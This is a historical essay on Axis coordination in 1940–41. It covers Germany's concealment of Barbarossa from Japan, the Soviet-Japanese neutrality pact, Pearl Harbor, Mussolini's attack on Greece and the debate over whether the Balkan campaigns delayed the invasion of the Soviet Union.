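By then Hitler had told his armed forces what he wanted from Japan. Keitel issued the instructions on 5 March 1941 in OKW's *Basic Order No. 24 regarding collaboration with Japan* (1941). The aim was to get Japan to attack in the Far East as soon as possible, which would tie down British forces and draw American attention to the Pacific. Hitler thought that capturing Singapore, Britain's main base in the region, would be a decisive success for all three powers. He wanted Japan to attack American bases only if the United States could not be kept out of the war.

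In return the services were to share German combat experience generously, along with economic and technical help. They could ask for something in exchange, but were not to let this hold up negotiations. Hitler told the navy to harmonise German and Japanese operational plans, although he could not yet set a date for the discussions to begin. In the last paragraph he forbade any hint of Barbarossa to the Japanese.

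The order was therefore rather strange, because Hitler expected Barbarossa to create especially favourable conditions for a Japanese attack (a reader of the draft wrote "slightly exaggerated" in the margin), but the Japanese could not plan around an operation they did not know about. He had told his commanders on 31 July 1940 that Russia was the "Far Eastern sword" of Britain and the United States, pointed at Japan. If Germany defeated Russia, he reasoned, Japan would be free to turn south and the Americans would have to worry about the Pacific. Hitler therefore had a fairly sensible role for Japan in his strategy, but he told the Japanese only part of it.

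According to Dülffer, the German leaders kept their plans secret because they were confident that they could beat the Soviet Union alone and thought Japanese participation would only complicate things. They may also have feared a leak, and Matsuoka soon gave them reason to.

### What Ribbentrop told Matsuoka

Matsuoka travelled to Europe on the Trans-Siberian railway and stopped in Moscow on 24 March. Still arguing for the four-power bloc, he told Stalin that the Japanese were "moral communists" and that the British and Americans were the common enemy of Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union. He also raised the main disputes between Japan and the Soviet Union and asked for an answer on his way home.

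ibiblio has the German minutes of his talks in Berlin between 27 March and 4 April. On the first morning Ribbentrop described relations with Russia as correct but not very friendly. He said that the German armies in the east were ready at any time, and that if the Russians took a threatening stand, Hitler would crush them within a few months. He added that he did not expect Stalin to be so unwise. Hitler was more reassuring that day. He mentioned 160 to 180 divisions available for defence against Russia, but said that he did not believe the danger would arise.

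Ribbentrop went further on 29 March, telling Matsuoka that Matsuoka could not report to the emperor that a German-Soviet conflict was inconceivable, because it was possible, though not probable. When Matsuoka suggested renewing the Anti-Comintern Pact, due to expire in the autumn, Ribbentrop would not commit himself, but he was certain that the situation would be clear by October.

Ribbentrop's broad hints went further than Order No. 24 allowed, and a suspicious listener might have inferred that Germany was preparing to invade. Each time, however, Ribbentrop said Germany would fight if Stalin did not act as it wished. He did not say that Hitler had already ordered preparations for an invasion whatever Stalin did. Matsuoka could therefore reasonably conclude that war was only one possibility, and that Stalin, who was being accommodating, would probably avoid it.

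Ribbentrop also promised that Germany would strike immediately if Russia attacked Japan, so the Japanese could move on Singapore without worrying about their northern border. If Germany had to fight Russia, he said, he would think it proper to keep the Japanese army out of that war, because Japan would help most by concentrating on Singapore. Three months later he asked Japan to join the war against Russia.

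The talks about Singapore were hardly an exchange of plans either. Ribbentrop wanted maps of the base so that Hitler could advise on the attack, and he offered experts on dive-bombing. Matsuoka said that some junior naval officers he knew expected to take the fortress in three months. He had doubled this estimate to be safe, and feared a critical situation with the United States if the siege lasted a year. He personally favored the attack but could not promise it. He did not dare mention his plans at home, where opponents in the cabinet would try to remove him. He asked the Germans not to telegraph anything about Singapore, because he trusted their discretion but not his countrymen's. If the emperor or the service ministers asked, he would tell them that the discussion had been hypothetical.

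On 4 April Hitler did give Matsuoka one firm promise, that Germany would take part promptly if Japan came into conflict with the United States. Junker (2023), in *Roosevelt and Hitler*, points out that this went beyond the Tripartite Pact, since it covered a war that Japan had started. He thinks Hitler made the offer because the pact had failed to deter the Americans and their entry into the war was looking more likely.

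### The neutrality pact

In Berlin, Matsuoka had twice asked Ribbentrop how to handle the Soviets on his way back. Matsuoka had proposed a non-aggression pact to them, they had offered a neutrality pact instead, and he could hardly avoid the subject in Moscow. On 28 March Ribbentrop recommended leaving it alone if possible, as it would probably not fit the present situation. The next day he advised a "purely formal, superficial" treatment. The previous November, Ribbentrop had offered Molotov his help in arranging such a treaty. He could not tell Matsuoka why he no longer favoured it without revealing Barbarossa, so he did not explain his advice, and Matsuoka ignored it.

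The bargaining in Moscow took about a week. Matsuoka wanted a non-aggression pact and hoped to buy the northern half of Sakhalin, where the Japanese already held oil and coal concessions. Molotov had earlier asked the Japanese ambassador whether the idea was "meant for a joke". By 9 April Matsuoka had dropped both demands, but the Soviets still insisted that Japan give up the concessions in return for neutrality, and he threatened to go home with nothing. Stalin gave way on the evening of 12 April, telling Matsuoka, with a matching gesture, that Matsuoka was choking him. Matsuoka promised in a letter to do his best to have the concessions ended, and the two sides signed the neutrality pact the next day.

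The treaty's four articles appear in ibiblio's *Soviet-Japanese Neutrality and Denunciation*. Japan and the Soviet Union promised to maintain peaceful relations and respect each other's territory. In Article Two, each promised to stay neutral throughout any conflict in which third powers attacked the other. The treaty would last five years and renew for another five unless one side gave notice a year before the first term ended. In a separate declaration, the Soviet Union promised to respect the territory of Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in Manchuria, and Japan promised to respect the territory of the Mongolian People's Republic, a Soviet ally.

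Article Two of the neutrality pact required Japan to stay out of the war Germany was about to start against the Soviet Union. This did not break the Tripartite Pact, which had left the Soviet Union out. Matsuoka assured Schulenburg that the neutrality pact would not affect the Tripartite Pact, but admitted that it contained no clause saying so. He also claimed that Ribbentrop had agreed in Berlin that Matsuoka might have to negotiate if the Russians were willing. The Berlin minutes record no such agreement, only Ribbentrop's advice to be superficial.

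The treaty had clear advantages for Japan. Matsuoka told Schulenburg that it would make a powerful impression on Chiang Kai-shek, whose Chinese government Japan was fighting, and would strengthen Japan against America and England. It also reduced the risk of the southward advance that the Germans had been urging on him. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, publicly called it epoch-making for Soviet-Japanese relations, according to Academia Sinica (1941).

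Stalin lowered the risk of fighting on two fronts, and he probably also wanted to show Germany that he was friendly. He appeared unannounced at the station as Matsuoka's train was about to leave, put his arm round Schulenburg's shoulders and told him that they must remain friends. Two days later, as a telegram at ibiblio shows, members of the Japanese embassy in Moscow were still saying that the treaty would help the Axis too, because the Soviet Union was ready to cooperate with it. They were following the policy of November 1940, which Hitler had abandoned four months before.

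The Japanese government learned little more from Berlin that spring. On 17 May Oshima asked Weizsäcker about German-Soviet relations and received an evasive answer. Rumours in Moscow had been more specific. On 24 April the German naval attaché there had reported a rumour, passed on by an Italian diplomat, that the British ambassador expected war on 22 June. The attaché called such rumours manifestly absurd. The date was right by chance, since Hitler did not fix it until the end of the month. Shortly before the invasion, Dülffer writes, some Germans did try to prepare the Japanese for it, but by then the neutrality pact had been in force for weeks. Hitler treated Italy no better. His letter explaining the decision to Mussolini is dated 21 June, the day before the attack.

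### The appeal of July 1941

Within a week of invading the Soviet Union, Germany was asking Japan to join the attack. On 28 June Ribbentrop told Ott, in a telegram held by UBC Library, that Oshima had agreed to press his government for speedy military action against the Soviet Union, and that Ott should do the same in Tokyo at every opportunity. In a telegram of 10 July, quoted by PHDN, Ribbentrop wrote that the Soviet Union was close to collapse and that he wanted Germans and Japanese to "join hands on the trans-Siberian railroad before winter starts". His evidence for the collapse came partly from a report by the Japanese ambassador in Moscow, which Matsuoka had passed on to Germany even though Japan had promised the Soviet Union neutrality.

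Hitler made the appeal himself when he received Oshima on 14 July. He warned that the Soviet Union and the United States would each put pressure on either Germany or Japan, and said that Germany and Japan had to annihilate them together. Dülffer calls this the alliance's only real opportunity for a global strategy, and thinks that Japanese participation would have damaged the Soviet Union's chances of survival immensely. Junker argues that even years after a Soviet defeat, Germany and Japan would have had no means of destroying the United States.

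The timing also weakened Hitler's request. He asked for help three weeks into the campaign, when he believed he had nearly won. The Japanese had not prepared for it because he had kept his plans secret from them, and his foreign minister had spent the spring urging them to attack southward instead.

### North or south

Japan's leaders had already made a provisional choice at a conference before the emperor on 2 July. According to a diplomatic telegram summarising the decision for Berlin, which American codebreakers translated and ibiblio hosts, Japan would keep trying to end the war in China and would advance southwards. It would prepare for every eventuality in the north, but would deal with the German-Soviet war "in our own way".

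The wording concealed a disagreement. Matsuoka had signed the neutrality pact in April, but after 22 June he argued for attacking the Soviet Union. Many army officers agreed with him, while the navy and other army officers wanted the oil, rubber and tin of Southeast Asia. On 13 July Ott reported that Japan would probably join the attack soon. He complained in *Telegram to Ribbentrop* (Ott, 1941) that the greatest obstacle was disunity among the "activist" groups, which pursued different aims without common leadership.

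During July and August the army built up its forces in Manchuria to about 700,000 men. But the general staff wanted to attack only if Stalin moved about half of his Far Eastern divisions west, and he did not move that many. Meanwhile Konoe reshuffled his cabinet to remove Matsuoka, and Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The Americans responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets. Together with British and Dutch sanctions, this amounted to an oil embargo, which Junker describes as leaving Japan with a choice between war and surrender. On 9 August the army gave up on attacking the Soviet Union that year.

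Matsuoka's successor, Admiral Teijiro Toyoda, explained Japan's position to the embassy in Berlin in a telegram of 31 July, also at ibiblio. He wrote that relations with Britain and the United States had become so strained that Japan had to secure the raw materials of the South Seas "to save its very life". He claimed that the army was preparing to take advantage of the German-Soviet war, but had to choose its moment. He replied to German complaints that Germany had started its war with Russia to suit itself, at the time least convenient for Japan. He proposed that in future each ally should use its own discretion and understand that cooperation did not require "complete symmetry of action". This accurately described how the alliance already worked, and Germany was poorly placed to object.

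Toyoda was not candid with the Germans either. In August he told the Soviet ambassador that Japan's policy had not changed, according to a telegram at ibiblio. On 15 August Ott asked him whether the assurances to Moscow were only meant to restrain the Soviets until Japan had finished preparing. Toyoda said yes, as his own report at ibiblio shows, although the army had dropped its plan for 1941 six days earlier.

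### Pearl Harbor

In the autumn of 1941 Japan was the ally preparing a large attack, and Germany knew only that something might happen. The Germans were already angry about Japan's talks with Washington. In October a Japanese diplomat in Berlin reported, in a telegram available on ibiblio, that everyone in the German foreign ministry from Weizsäcker down was "thoroughly disgusted" because Japan would not tell Ott what was in the negotiations.

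Before attacking, the Japanese wanted to know that Germany would join them. On the evening of 28 November, Ribbentrop assured Oshima that if Japan went to war with the United States, Germany would join immediately and make no separate peace. When Ribbentrop asked about Japan's intentions, Oshima replied that he knew of nothing concrete. Oshima's report of the exchange to Tokyo is now at ibiblio. He was telling the truth, as his government had not informed him, although the strike force had sailed for Hawaii two days before.

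On 30 November the Japanese government instructed Oshima to warn the Germans very secretly that war might break out suddenly, and "quicker than anyone dreams". The text of the message at ibiblio gives neither a date nor a target. Mussolini promised on 3 December that Italy would also join, according to the University of Virginia Law Library's *Collaboration Between Japan, Germany and Italy*. Junker writes that Hitler had decided to support Japan by 4 December at the latest, without knowing about Pearl Harbor.

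Japan's secrecy was more justified than its government realised, because the Americans had translated both the report of 28 November and the warning of 30 November by 1 December. If the Japanese government had cabled the date and the target to Oshima, the US Navy would very likely have had them before the attack. A courier could have carried the plan, but Germany could have made only limited use of it, since it had no forces in the Pacific and needed no persuading to join.

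Barbarossa was different because Germany's silence affected what its partner did. If Hitler had told the Japanese in March, Matsuoka might not have signed the neutrality pact, or might have signed it with a clause that left Japan free. Hitler bore no grudge over Pearl Harbor. On 14 December he gave Oshima a gold decoration and told him that Japan had been right to attack without first declaring war. He said he had done the same and expected to do so again.

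### Soviet troops and the road to Vladivostok

According to a popular story, Richard Sorge, a German journalist in Tokyo who spied for Soviet military intelligence, reported in September 1941 that Japan would not attack the Soviet Union that year. In this story, the report allowed Stalin to bring his Siberian divisions west, and they saved Moscow.

Soviet transfers from the east began long before Sorge sent his report. The 16th Army started moving west from the region beyond Lake Baikal in May 1941, before Germany attacked, and other divisions followed in the summer. Soviet accounts put the total taken from the Far Eastern Front that summer and autumn at about eighteen divisions, with more than 120,000 men and some 2,200 light tanks. Divisions from the Far East fought well outside Moscow, but historians who have studied the battle since Soviet records opened stress that most of the fresh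 Soviet forces there were newly raised formations from other parts of the country.

Stalin replaced the troops he sent west from the Soviet Far East with local conscripts. By Soviet figures, the forces facing Japan grew from roughly 700,000 when Germany invaded to about 1.3 million on 1 December 1941. The new units had less training and fewer tanks, so these totals overstate their strength. Still, Stalin plainly did not trust the neutrality pact enough to leave the border unguarded, and the Japanese army in Manchuria kept many Soviet soldiers away from the German front without attacking.

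Japan's neutrality probably helped the Soviet Union more through shipping. In early December 1941, while negotiating the treaty against a separate peace, the Germans wanted Japan to guarantee in writing that it would stop American supplies from reaching Vladivostok, the main Soviet port on the Pacific. Togo replied on 6 December (text at ibiblio) that Japan would seize American ships bound for the Soviet Union once it was at war with the United States, but could not interfere with Soviet ships while it needed to avoid a war with Moscow. He told Oshima to assure the Germans that the goods were neither large in quantity nor high in quality. If they still insisted, Japan would rather postpone the treaty.

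The Germans gave way, and the treaty of 11 December does not mention the matter. But Hitler himself raised the shipments with Oshima, in a conversation recorded in a volume at the University of Virginia Law Library. Oshima answered that Japan could easily stop them because the ships had to pass through straits within range of its guns, and that the Americans would probably send no more anyway.

American supplies for the Soviet Union crossed the Pacific in ships flying the Soviet flag, many of them transferred from the American merchant fleet, and the Japanese mostly let them through. By American government figures, about 8.2 million of the 17.5 million long tons shipped to the Soviet Union between 1941 and 1945, or 47 per cent, went to its Far Eastern ports. The Persian Gulf route carried 24 per cent and the convoys to northern Russia 23 per cent. Japan therefore let through about twice as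 much cargo as went by the northern convoys, which German submarines and aircraft were fighting to stop.

The tonnage makes the Pacific route look somewhat more important than it was. To keep within the terms of neutrality, the Americans sent food, fuel, locomotives and other non-military goods that way, and sent weapons through the Arctic and Persia. Most of the Pacific cargo arrived after the Soviets had survived the worst year of the war. If Japan had closed the straits, the Americans could have moved part of the cargo to other routes, though the Persian ports and railways could not handle large volumes until 1943. The cargo still mattered, because Soviet soldiers needed food and their army needed railways to advance. Togo's assurance about small quantities was badly wrong.

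### A German-Soviet peace or a second front

Japan would not join Germany's war with the Soviet Union, so Japan's leaders tried to end that war. If Germany and the Soviet Union made peace, Germany could turn its whole strength against Britain and the United States, the enemies it shared with Japan. The Japanese government was considering such a peace before Pearl Harbor. In a telegram of 21 November 1941, available at ibiblio, it told Oshima that peace seemed remote, but that Germany might prefer to avoid a long Soviet resistance and move its forces elsewhere. Dülffer finds that in the following years the Japanese wavered between declaring war on the Soviet Union, the less likely course, and persuading Germany to make a separate peace.

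Neither Germany nor the Soviet Union would cooperate with Japan's efforts to broker peace between them. Hitler was fighting for an empire in the east, which a compromise could not give him. In September 1943 the Japanese offered to send a special envoy to Moscow, and Molotov refused. A year later, with the Red Army on the Vistula, Oshima urged Hitler in person to make peace but failed to persuade him.

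Hitler again doubted, according to Dülffer, whether a working military alliance with Japan was desirable, but Ribbentrop and to some extent the German navy kept courting the Japanese. After its defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, Germany again seriously asked Japan to attack the Soviet Union. In March Oshima replied that his government understood the request but could not enter another war in the present situation. By then Japan had lost four aircraft carriers at Midway and had just abandoned Guadalcanal.

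Japan was asking Germany to give up its main war aim, and Germany was asking Japan to fight another great power. Japan's proposal made more strategic sense because it would have concentrated all three powers on the same two enemies, whereas a Japanese attack in 1943 would have spread the weakest remaining army reserves over another front. But it depended on Hitler giving up the war he cared about most and on Stalin trusting him again.

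### The case for Japanese neutrality

From Japan's point of view, staying out of the German-Soviet war in 1941 was reasonable. Its army had been fighting in China for four years and had lost badly to Soviet tanks at Nomonhan. Siberia could not supply what Japan needed. In Berlin, Matsuoka had estimated that Japan could get at most two million tons of oil from northern Sakhalin, while the Dutch East Indies produced about eight million a year. After the embargo, an attack would have used up fuel reserves that the conquered region could do little to replace. Winter was also approaching, and even a successful attack would have left the Japanese thousands of kilometres from the most important Soviet factories and armies.

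Japan also had very little obligation to Germany, under the Tripartite Pact or otherwise. Hitler had neither consulted nor warned the Japanese before invading the Soviet Union, and Ribbentrop had told them they would help most by attacking Singapore, a course they broadly followed.

Dülffer makes the best opposing argument, that the summer of 1941 was the one time when a second front might have broken the Soviet Union, and that its fall would have left Britain and the United States facing a much stronger Germany. A smaller attack might also have been enough to close Vladivostok. This is possible, but Japan would have borne most of the burden of such an attack while Germany took most of the gain, and Japan had no agreement on what it would get in return or on what Germany would do about the American navy.

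The main mistake Japan's leaders made was to stay neutral toward the Soviet Union while fighting the United States. Japan could not defeat the Americans alone, and its leaders were counting on Germany to win in Europe. Yet they did little to help Germany win, and they let supplies through to the Soviet army, which was preventing a German victory. Neutrality then protected Japan only while Stalin was fighting Germany. On 5 April 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Molotov gave notice that the Soviet Union would not renew the pact, partly on the ground that Japan had been aiding Germany. The pact's five-year term still had a year to run, and that summer the Japanese government asked Moscow to mediate a peace with the Allies. Instead, the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Manchuria the next morning.

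## Italy's parallel war in Greece and North Africa

Germany and Italy had far more reason to plan together than Germany and Japan did. They had the same main enemy from June 1940, and both had armies in North Africa from February 1941. Even so, Mussolini attacked Greece in October 1940 against Hitler's wishes, and within four months Germany had to rescue Italian armies in Albania and Libya.

### Fighting beside Germany

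In a secret memorandum of 31 March 1940, Mussolini told the king and his military chiefs that Italy would fight a war "parallel" to Germany's. He meant a war for Italian aims, in Italian theatres and under Italian command. He and Hitler had agreed before the war that the Mediterranean and the Adriatic were Italian spheres of interest, according to *The Italians Carry the War into Greece*, a chapter of the British official history. Mussolini therefore saw little need to ask Hitler's permission to act there.

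He expected a short war and wanted to have earned a share of the winnings. Marshal Pietro Badoglio, chief of the Italian general staff, was against entering the war. Badoglio (1948), in *Italy in the Second World War*, recalls Mussolini telling him on 26 May that it would be over by September, and that he needed "a few thousand dead" to attend the peace conference as a belligerent. Three days later Mussolini warned the service chiefs that if Italy waited even two weeks, the Germans would think it had arrived after the danger was past. (Badoglio wrote in 1944 and had a lot to explain away, but he took the second conversation from a shorthand record.)

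The campaign against France was Mussolini's first disappointment. He wanted Nice, Corsica and Tunisia, and on 15 June he ordered an attack in the Alps within three days, although Badoglio told him that the army was deployed for defence and needed twenty-five days to prepare. The Italians gained very little ground and suffered many cases of frostbite. Hitler then left France most of its territory to keep its colonies neutral, which put Corsica and Tunisia out of reach, as *The doomed Invasion* points out. Mussolini still had no victory of his own and looked for one in Egypt and the Balkans.

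### German tanks for Libya

In September Marshal Rodolfo Graziani's army crossed from Libya into Egypt. It took Sidi Barrani, 90 kilometres from the border, on 16 September and halted there because of supply problems, according to Omniatlas' *Europe 1940* (1940). Most of Graziani's infantry had no motor transport, and he spent the next three months building up stores.

Hitler did not expect the Italians to be ready for the final drive into the Nile delta before the autumn of 1941, and wanted German troops to take part. *The Military-Political Situation in the Balkans*, part of a US Army study, records that the German army began preparing about one panzer corps for the desert. On 4 October 1940, at the Brenner Pass, Hitler offered Mussolini mechanised troops. Mussolini replied that he needed no help to reach Mersa Matruh, the next town along the coast, but might want some tanks and dive-bombers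 for the later advance on Alexandria.

German interest then declined too. Wilhelm von Thoma, a panzer general whom the army had sent to Libya, reported that supplying a force there would be very hard. By 4 November Hitler doubted that an offensive in North Africa was wise while Italy did not control the Mediterranean. In Directive No. 18 of 12 November, he made German support conditional on the Italians reaching Mersa Matruh first.

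Badoglio's account of what happened next is hard to reconcile with this directive. On 15 November (Rickard, 2007, *15 November 1940*), he met Keitel at Innsbruck. Mussolini had told him to ask for a large share of the 700 tanks that the Germans said they had captured from the French, but to refuse an armoured division, because once the Germans got a footing in the country "we shall never be rid of them". According to Badoglio, Keitel refused to hand over the French tanks and offered two armoured divisions instead, which Badoglio very reluctantly turned down. Keitel is unlikely to have made an unconditional offer three days after Hitler's directive. He may have meant the later stage of the advance, or Badoglio may have mixed up several offers from that autumn. But Mussolini clearly wanted German equipment and wanted to keep German units out of Libya for as long as he could.

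By mid-November the refusal probably made little difference. The British attacked on 9 December, and in early 1941 the Germans took about a month to get their first ground troops to Tripoli after deciding to send them. If Mussolini had accepted the tanks in September or early October, they might have arrived in time.

### The decision to attack Greece

In July Mussolini had sent Ciano to Berlin to discuss an attack on Yugoslavia, for which Italy would have needed German help, but Hitler replied that he did not want the war to spread to the Balkans. Italy could attack Greece on its own. On 12 August Francesco Jacomoni, the governor of Italian-occupied Albania, and General Sebastiano Visconti Prasca, the military commander there, assured Mussolini that it would be easy to seize Corfu and the coast of Epirus, in north-western Greece. The Germans objected again when the Italians told them what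 Mussolini had in mind, and in early October he seemed undecided.

On 7 October, the first German troops entered Romania to protect its oilfields and train its army. Germany and Italy had jointly guaranteed Romania's borders on 30 August, but Germany gave Italy no official notice. Ciano's diary entry for 12 October, quoted in Histclo's *War and social upheaval*, describes Mussolini as indignant. "Hitler always faces me with a fait accompli," Mussolini told him. He said that this time he would pay Hitler back in his own coin, and that Hitler would read about the occupation of Greece in the newspapers. The British official history suggests that Mussolini also had a strategic reason, since German troops in Romania made Turkey less likely to intervene if Italy attacked Greece.

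On 15 October Mussolini called a meeting at the Palazzo Venezia in Rome. Visconti Prasca promised a swift operation against little or no resistance, provided that it began before the rains. Jacomoni said that he could hardly hold the Albanians back from liberating Epirus, and Ciano claimed to have enough support inside Greece to ensure success. Badoglio thought that Italy would have to occupy the whole country, which would take twenty divisions, and it had nine in Albania. Mussolini approved Visconti Prasca's plan anyway. The army would take Epirus first and march on Athens later. Ciano would stage a border incident, and the attack would begin on 26 October. (HistoryNet writes that Mussolini had already chosen the 28th, the anniversary of the Fascist seizure of power. If so, it is odd that the meeting settled on a different day.)

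Badoglio lists the heads of the navy and air force among those present at the meeting, but the minutes do not. A few days later, the navy told him that it could not land the three divisions meant to reinforce the march on Athens, because the channel to the port was blocked. King Boris of Bulgaria declined Mussolini's invitation to join the attack, which left the Greeks free to move troops away from the Bulgarian border. Mussolini had also ordered the demobilisation of about half the army stationed in Italy at the beginning of October, but he still went ahead with the attack on Greece, two days later than planned.

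The two Italian campaigns were not coordinated with each other either. In *The Chargé in Italy (Reed) to the Secretary of State*, Reed passed on a report from a source in Rome that Badoglio wanted any attack on Greece to coincide with an advance in Egypt, but that Graziani refused to move until he had more equipment and reinforcements. The telegram reached Washington on 26 October, and the source expected the attack that weekend, so word of the plan had leaked.

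### What Hitler knew

The Germans had plenty of warning of Mussolini's attack on Greece, although it is often described as a complete surprise to Hitler. Badoglio told the German military attaché in Rome, Enno von Rintelen, that the troop movements in Albania were a precaution in case the British violated Greek neutrality. Rintelen did not believe him and reported to the German High Command that everything pointed to an attack on 28 October. Ribbentrop told Hitler of the preparations on 19 October, and Hitler decided not to interfere. The same day Mussolini wrote to Hitler that he was determined to deal with Greece very quickly, but gave no date. The letter may have reached Hitler late, since he was travelling to meet the Spanish and French leaders. By the time he arrived in Florence on 28 October to tell Mussolini about those talks, Italian troops had been in Greece for several hours.

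In Florence, Hitler offered airborne troops for use in Crete and did not complain about the attack. On 20 November, when the Italians were retreating, he wrote to Mussolini that he had wanted to ask him to wait for a better season, or at least until after the American presidential election, and not to attack without first seizing Crete. The advice was sensible, but it came more than three weeks after the attack began. At Innsbruck, Keitel told Badoglio that he would have flown to Rome to prevent the attack if anyone had warned him, although Rintelen had warned Keitel's headquarters.

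Badoglio replied that Mussolini had ordered him to tell the Germans nothing. That order broke the terms of the alliance, as Badoglio says he pointed out at the time, but it does not explain why Hitler did not object once he knew. Hitler may have been reluctant to quarrel over a region he had recognised as Italian, or he may have expected an easy victory. Germany and Italy had no joint staff that could have compared Visconti Prasca's nine divisions with Badoglio's twenty, or asked why the plan left out Crete.

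### Ciano's diary as evidence

The best-known evidence that Mussolini wanted revenge for Romania is Ciano's diary. Smyth's *The Ciano Papers* describes how Ciano wrote it by hand in Red Cross calendar notebooks, usually one page for each day. This makes it more useful for dates and moods than a memoir written after the war.

However, Ciano was not writing only for himself. He showed parts of the diary to friends and foreign visitors, and Mussolini sometimes told him what to put in it. According to one of his friends, Ciano believed that publishing it would restore his reputation even among his enemies. In 1943 he tried to trade the diary to the Germans for his freedom. *The Crazy Gang*, a review in The Spectator, doubted that he published it out of revenge, but Paoletti's warning that he rearranged it before his death still applies.

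Ciano had a particular reason to slant his account of the decision to attack Greece. He was one of the main promoters of the war and treated Albania as his private domain, and Badoglio calls him the "evil genius" of the campaign. His diary entry of 12 October conveniently attributes the decision to Mussolini's wounded pride.

Some independent evidence supports the entry, though. U.S. Naval Institute's *Mediterranean War Extended* (1940) reported that British diplomats were already suggesting in 1940 that Italy had attacked Greece as a counterweight to the German move into Romania. Badoglio, who finished his memoir before the diary was published, also remembered Mussolini promising to repay the Germans in their own coin. In his version, the grievances were Norway and the offensive in the west, which Germany had told Italy nothing about. Mussolini very probably did want to get even with Hitler.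 But he had been studying an invasion of Greece since the summer, so Romania probably explains the timing better than the choice of target.

### The Greek counter-offensive

The Italians attacked with about 87,000 men, 463 aircraft and 163 light tanks. The Greeks had mobilised only three divisions and part of a fourth, because their government was anxious not to provoke Italy. They had no tanks and about 160 aircraft, but their positions were good. Western Greece is mountainous and had few roads, most of them bad, and the rain that Visconti Prasca had feared was beginning. The Italian armoured division could operate only in the more open areas. The Alpine troops who were supposed to secure the passes of the Pindus mountains advanced too far ahead and were nearly surrounded.

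On 14 November the Greeks opened a counter-offensive, according to *The German Campaign in Greece (Operation MARITA)*, another part of the US Army study. They drove deep into Albania and threatened Valona, the main Italian supply port. In a letter to Hitler on 29 November, Mussolini blamed the weather, the desertion of nearly all the Albanians in his units, and Bulgaria, whose attitude had allowed the Greeks to bring eight divisions across from Thrace. General Ugo Cavallero replaced Badoglio in December.

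By January 1941 Italy had some 272,000 men in Albania, in 25 divisions, more than Badoglio had said it would take to occupy all of Greece. Mussolini came to watch a new offensive begin on 9 March, but within a week it had failed. In the whole campaign Italy lost nearly 14,000 killed, more than 50,000 wounded and 25,000 missing, as well as about 12,000 cases of frostbite. The Greeks lost more than 13,000 killed, including those who died fighting the Germans in April.

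### The defeat in Libya

On 9 December 1940 about 36,000 British and Indian troops attacked the Italian camps around Sidi Barrani. The British commander in the Middle East, General Archibald Wavell, had kept the plan so secret that he told Churchill about it only by word of mouth, through a visiting minister. He had intended a raid of a few days, but the Italian positions collapsed so fast that he continued the offensive for two months, with Australian troops taking over much of the fighting.

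| Battle | Dates | Italian prisoners (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Sidi Barrani | 9-12 December 1940 | 38,000 |
| Bardia | 3-5 January 1941 | 40,000 |
| Tobruk | 21-22 January 1941 | 25,000 |
| Beda Fomm | 5-7 February 1941 | 25,000 |

Altogether the British and their allies took about 130,000 prisoners, about 400 tanks and more than 800 guns, while about 500 of their own men were killed. They advanced 800 kilometres and occupied the eastern half of Libya.

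The Greek campaign made this defeat worse. In July Mussolini had given Libya priority for Italian resources, but from November reinforcements went to the army in Albania, along with lorries that Graziani badly needed. But Greece was probably not the main cause of the defeat. Graziani had put infantry without enough vehicles or good anti-tank guns into camps too far apart to support one another. A few thousand more lorries would have saved some of these troops but would not have stopped the British tanks.

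### The German rescue

Before the end of December, the Italians asked for the German armoured division that Mussolini had been keen to keep out. A German air corps moved to Sicily, and German transport aircraft flew about 30,000 Italian soldiers to Albania. General Erwin Rommel and the first German ground troops reached Tripoli in February 1941. Hitler worried that Italy might collapse if it lost Libya. When Hitler met Mussolini in January, Ribbentrop told Ciano that he saw no possibility of the war ending before 1942, according to a diary extract in the Nuremberg Trials Project. By then Mussolini could no longer expect the short war he had counted on, and he lacked the means to fight separately from Germany.

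Hitler had a more direct interest in Greece. The British had landed in Crete within days of the Italian attack, and he believed that their bombers could now reach the Romanian oilfields. On 4 November he ordered plans for an invasion of northern Greece. He assigned ten divisions to it on 12 November, and a month later the plan called for twenty-four divisions and allowed for an invasion of the whole mainland. In March 1941 Britain sent an expeditionary force of about 53,000 men to help the Greeks. On 27 March officers in Belgrade overthrew the Yugoslav government, which had just joined the Tripartite Pact, and Hitler decided to invade Yugoslavia too.

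Both invasions began on 6 April. As the German planners expected, the Greeks had too few troops to hold their northern borders, because fourteen Greek divisions were in Albania. Mussolini's failed attack had thus helped the Germans, though nobody had planned it. The Germans took Salonika in three days and the whole mainland by the end of the month. The Greek commander in Epirus surrendered to the Germans on his own initiative to avoid surrendering to the Italians. Mussolini protested, and on 23 April the Greeks had to sign again with an Italian general present.

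### The delay of Barbarossa

According to a popular argument, Mussolini's attack on Greece saved Moscow. In this account, Hitler planned to invade the Soviet Union on 15 May 1941 but had to deal with the Balkans first, so he started five weeks late and winter caught his army in front of the Soviet capital. Defense Media Network thinks the delay proved fatal, but that the Greek campaign had a smaller effect than people usually assume.

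There is good evidence that the Balkan campaigns led Germany to postpone Barbarossa. On 27 March Hitler estimated that attacking Yugoslavia would delay the invasion by about four weeks. On 7 April the commander-in-chief of the army, Field Marshal Walther von Brauchitsch, postponed it by four to six weeks, citing the Yugoslav operation. Both facts come from *The Relationship Between the Campaigns in the Balkans and the Invasion*, the last part of the US Army study. Tanks and lorries returning from the Balkans needed at least three weeks of repairs in Germany, and two panzer divisions that had reached southern Greece missed the start of Barbarossa. The air force had lost many transport aircraft and trained parachutists in capturing Crete. General Ewald von Kleist, who led the main tank force in the south, said after the war that most of his tanks had come from the Balkans and needed an overhaul.

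The opposing case begins with Hitler's directive for Barbarossa, which set 15 May as the deadline for preparations but did not fix a date for the attack, as *The advent of war* (2013) also notes. The Israeli historian van Creveld, in *The German Attack on the USSR*, found German planning papers that assumed 22 May, the end of May or 1 June. By his count, Barbarossa involved 152 divisions, while the Germans had used or earmarked only 29 for the Balkans. Three of these stayed in Greece, and eleven went into a reserve that the army did not need on the first day. That left fifteen, about a tenth of the invasion force, and several of them had not fought in the Balkans. The 16th Panzer Division, for example, had only watched the Turkish border. Van Creveld calculates that it was ready to go east by 15 May, yet the army did not send it until June.

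Van Creveld attributes the delay to a shortage of vehicles. In August 1940 Hitler had ordered the army to expand from 120 divisions to 180, and German factories could not equip them all in time. About 40 per cent of the army's divisions had to use captured French equipment, and several motorised divisions that had never been near the Balkans were still collecting lorries in late May and June. Van Creveld concludes that the invasion of the Soviet Union could not have started much earlier in any case, and puts the delay at three weeks at most. The weather supports this conclusion, since spring came late in 1941 and some of the river valleys on the invasion route were still under water at the beginning of June.

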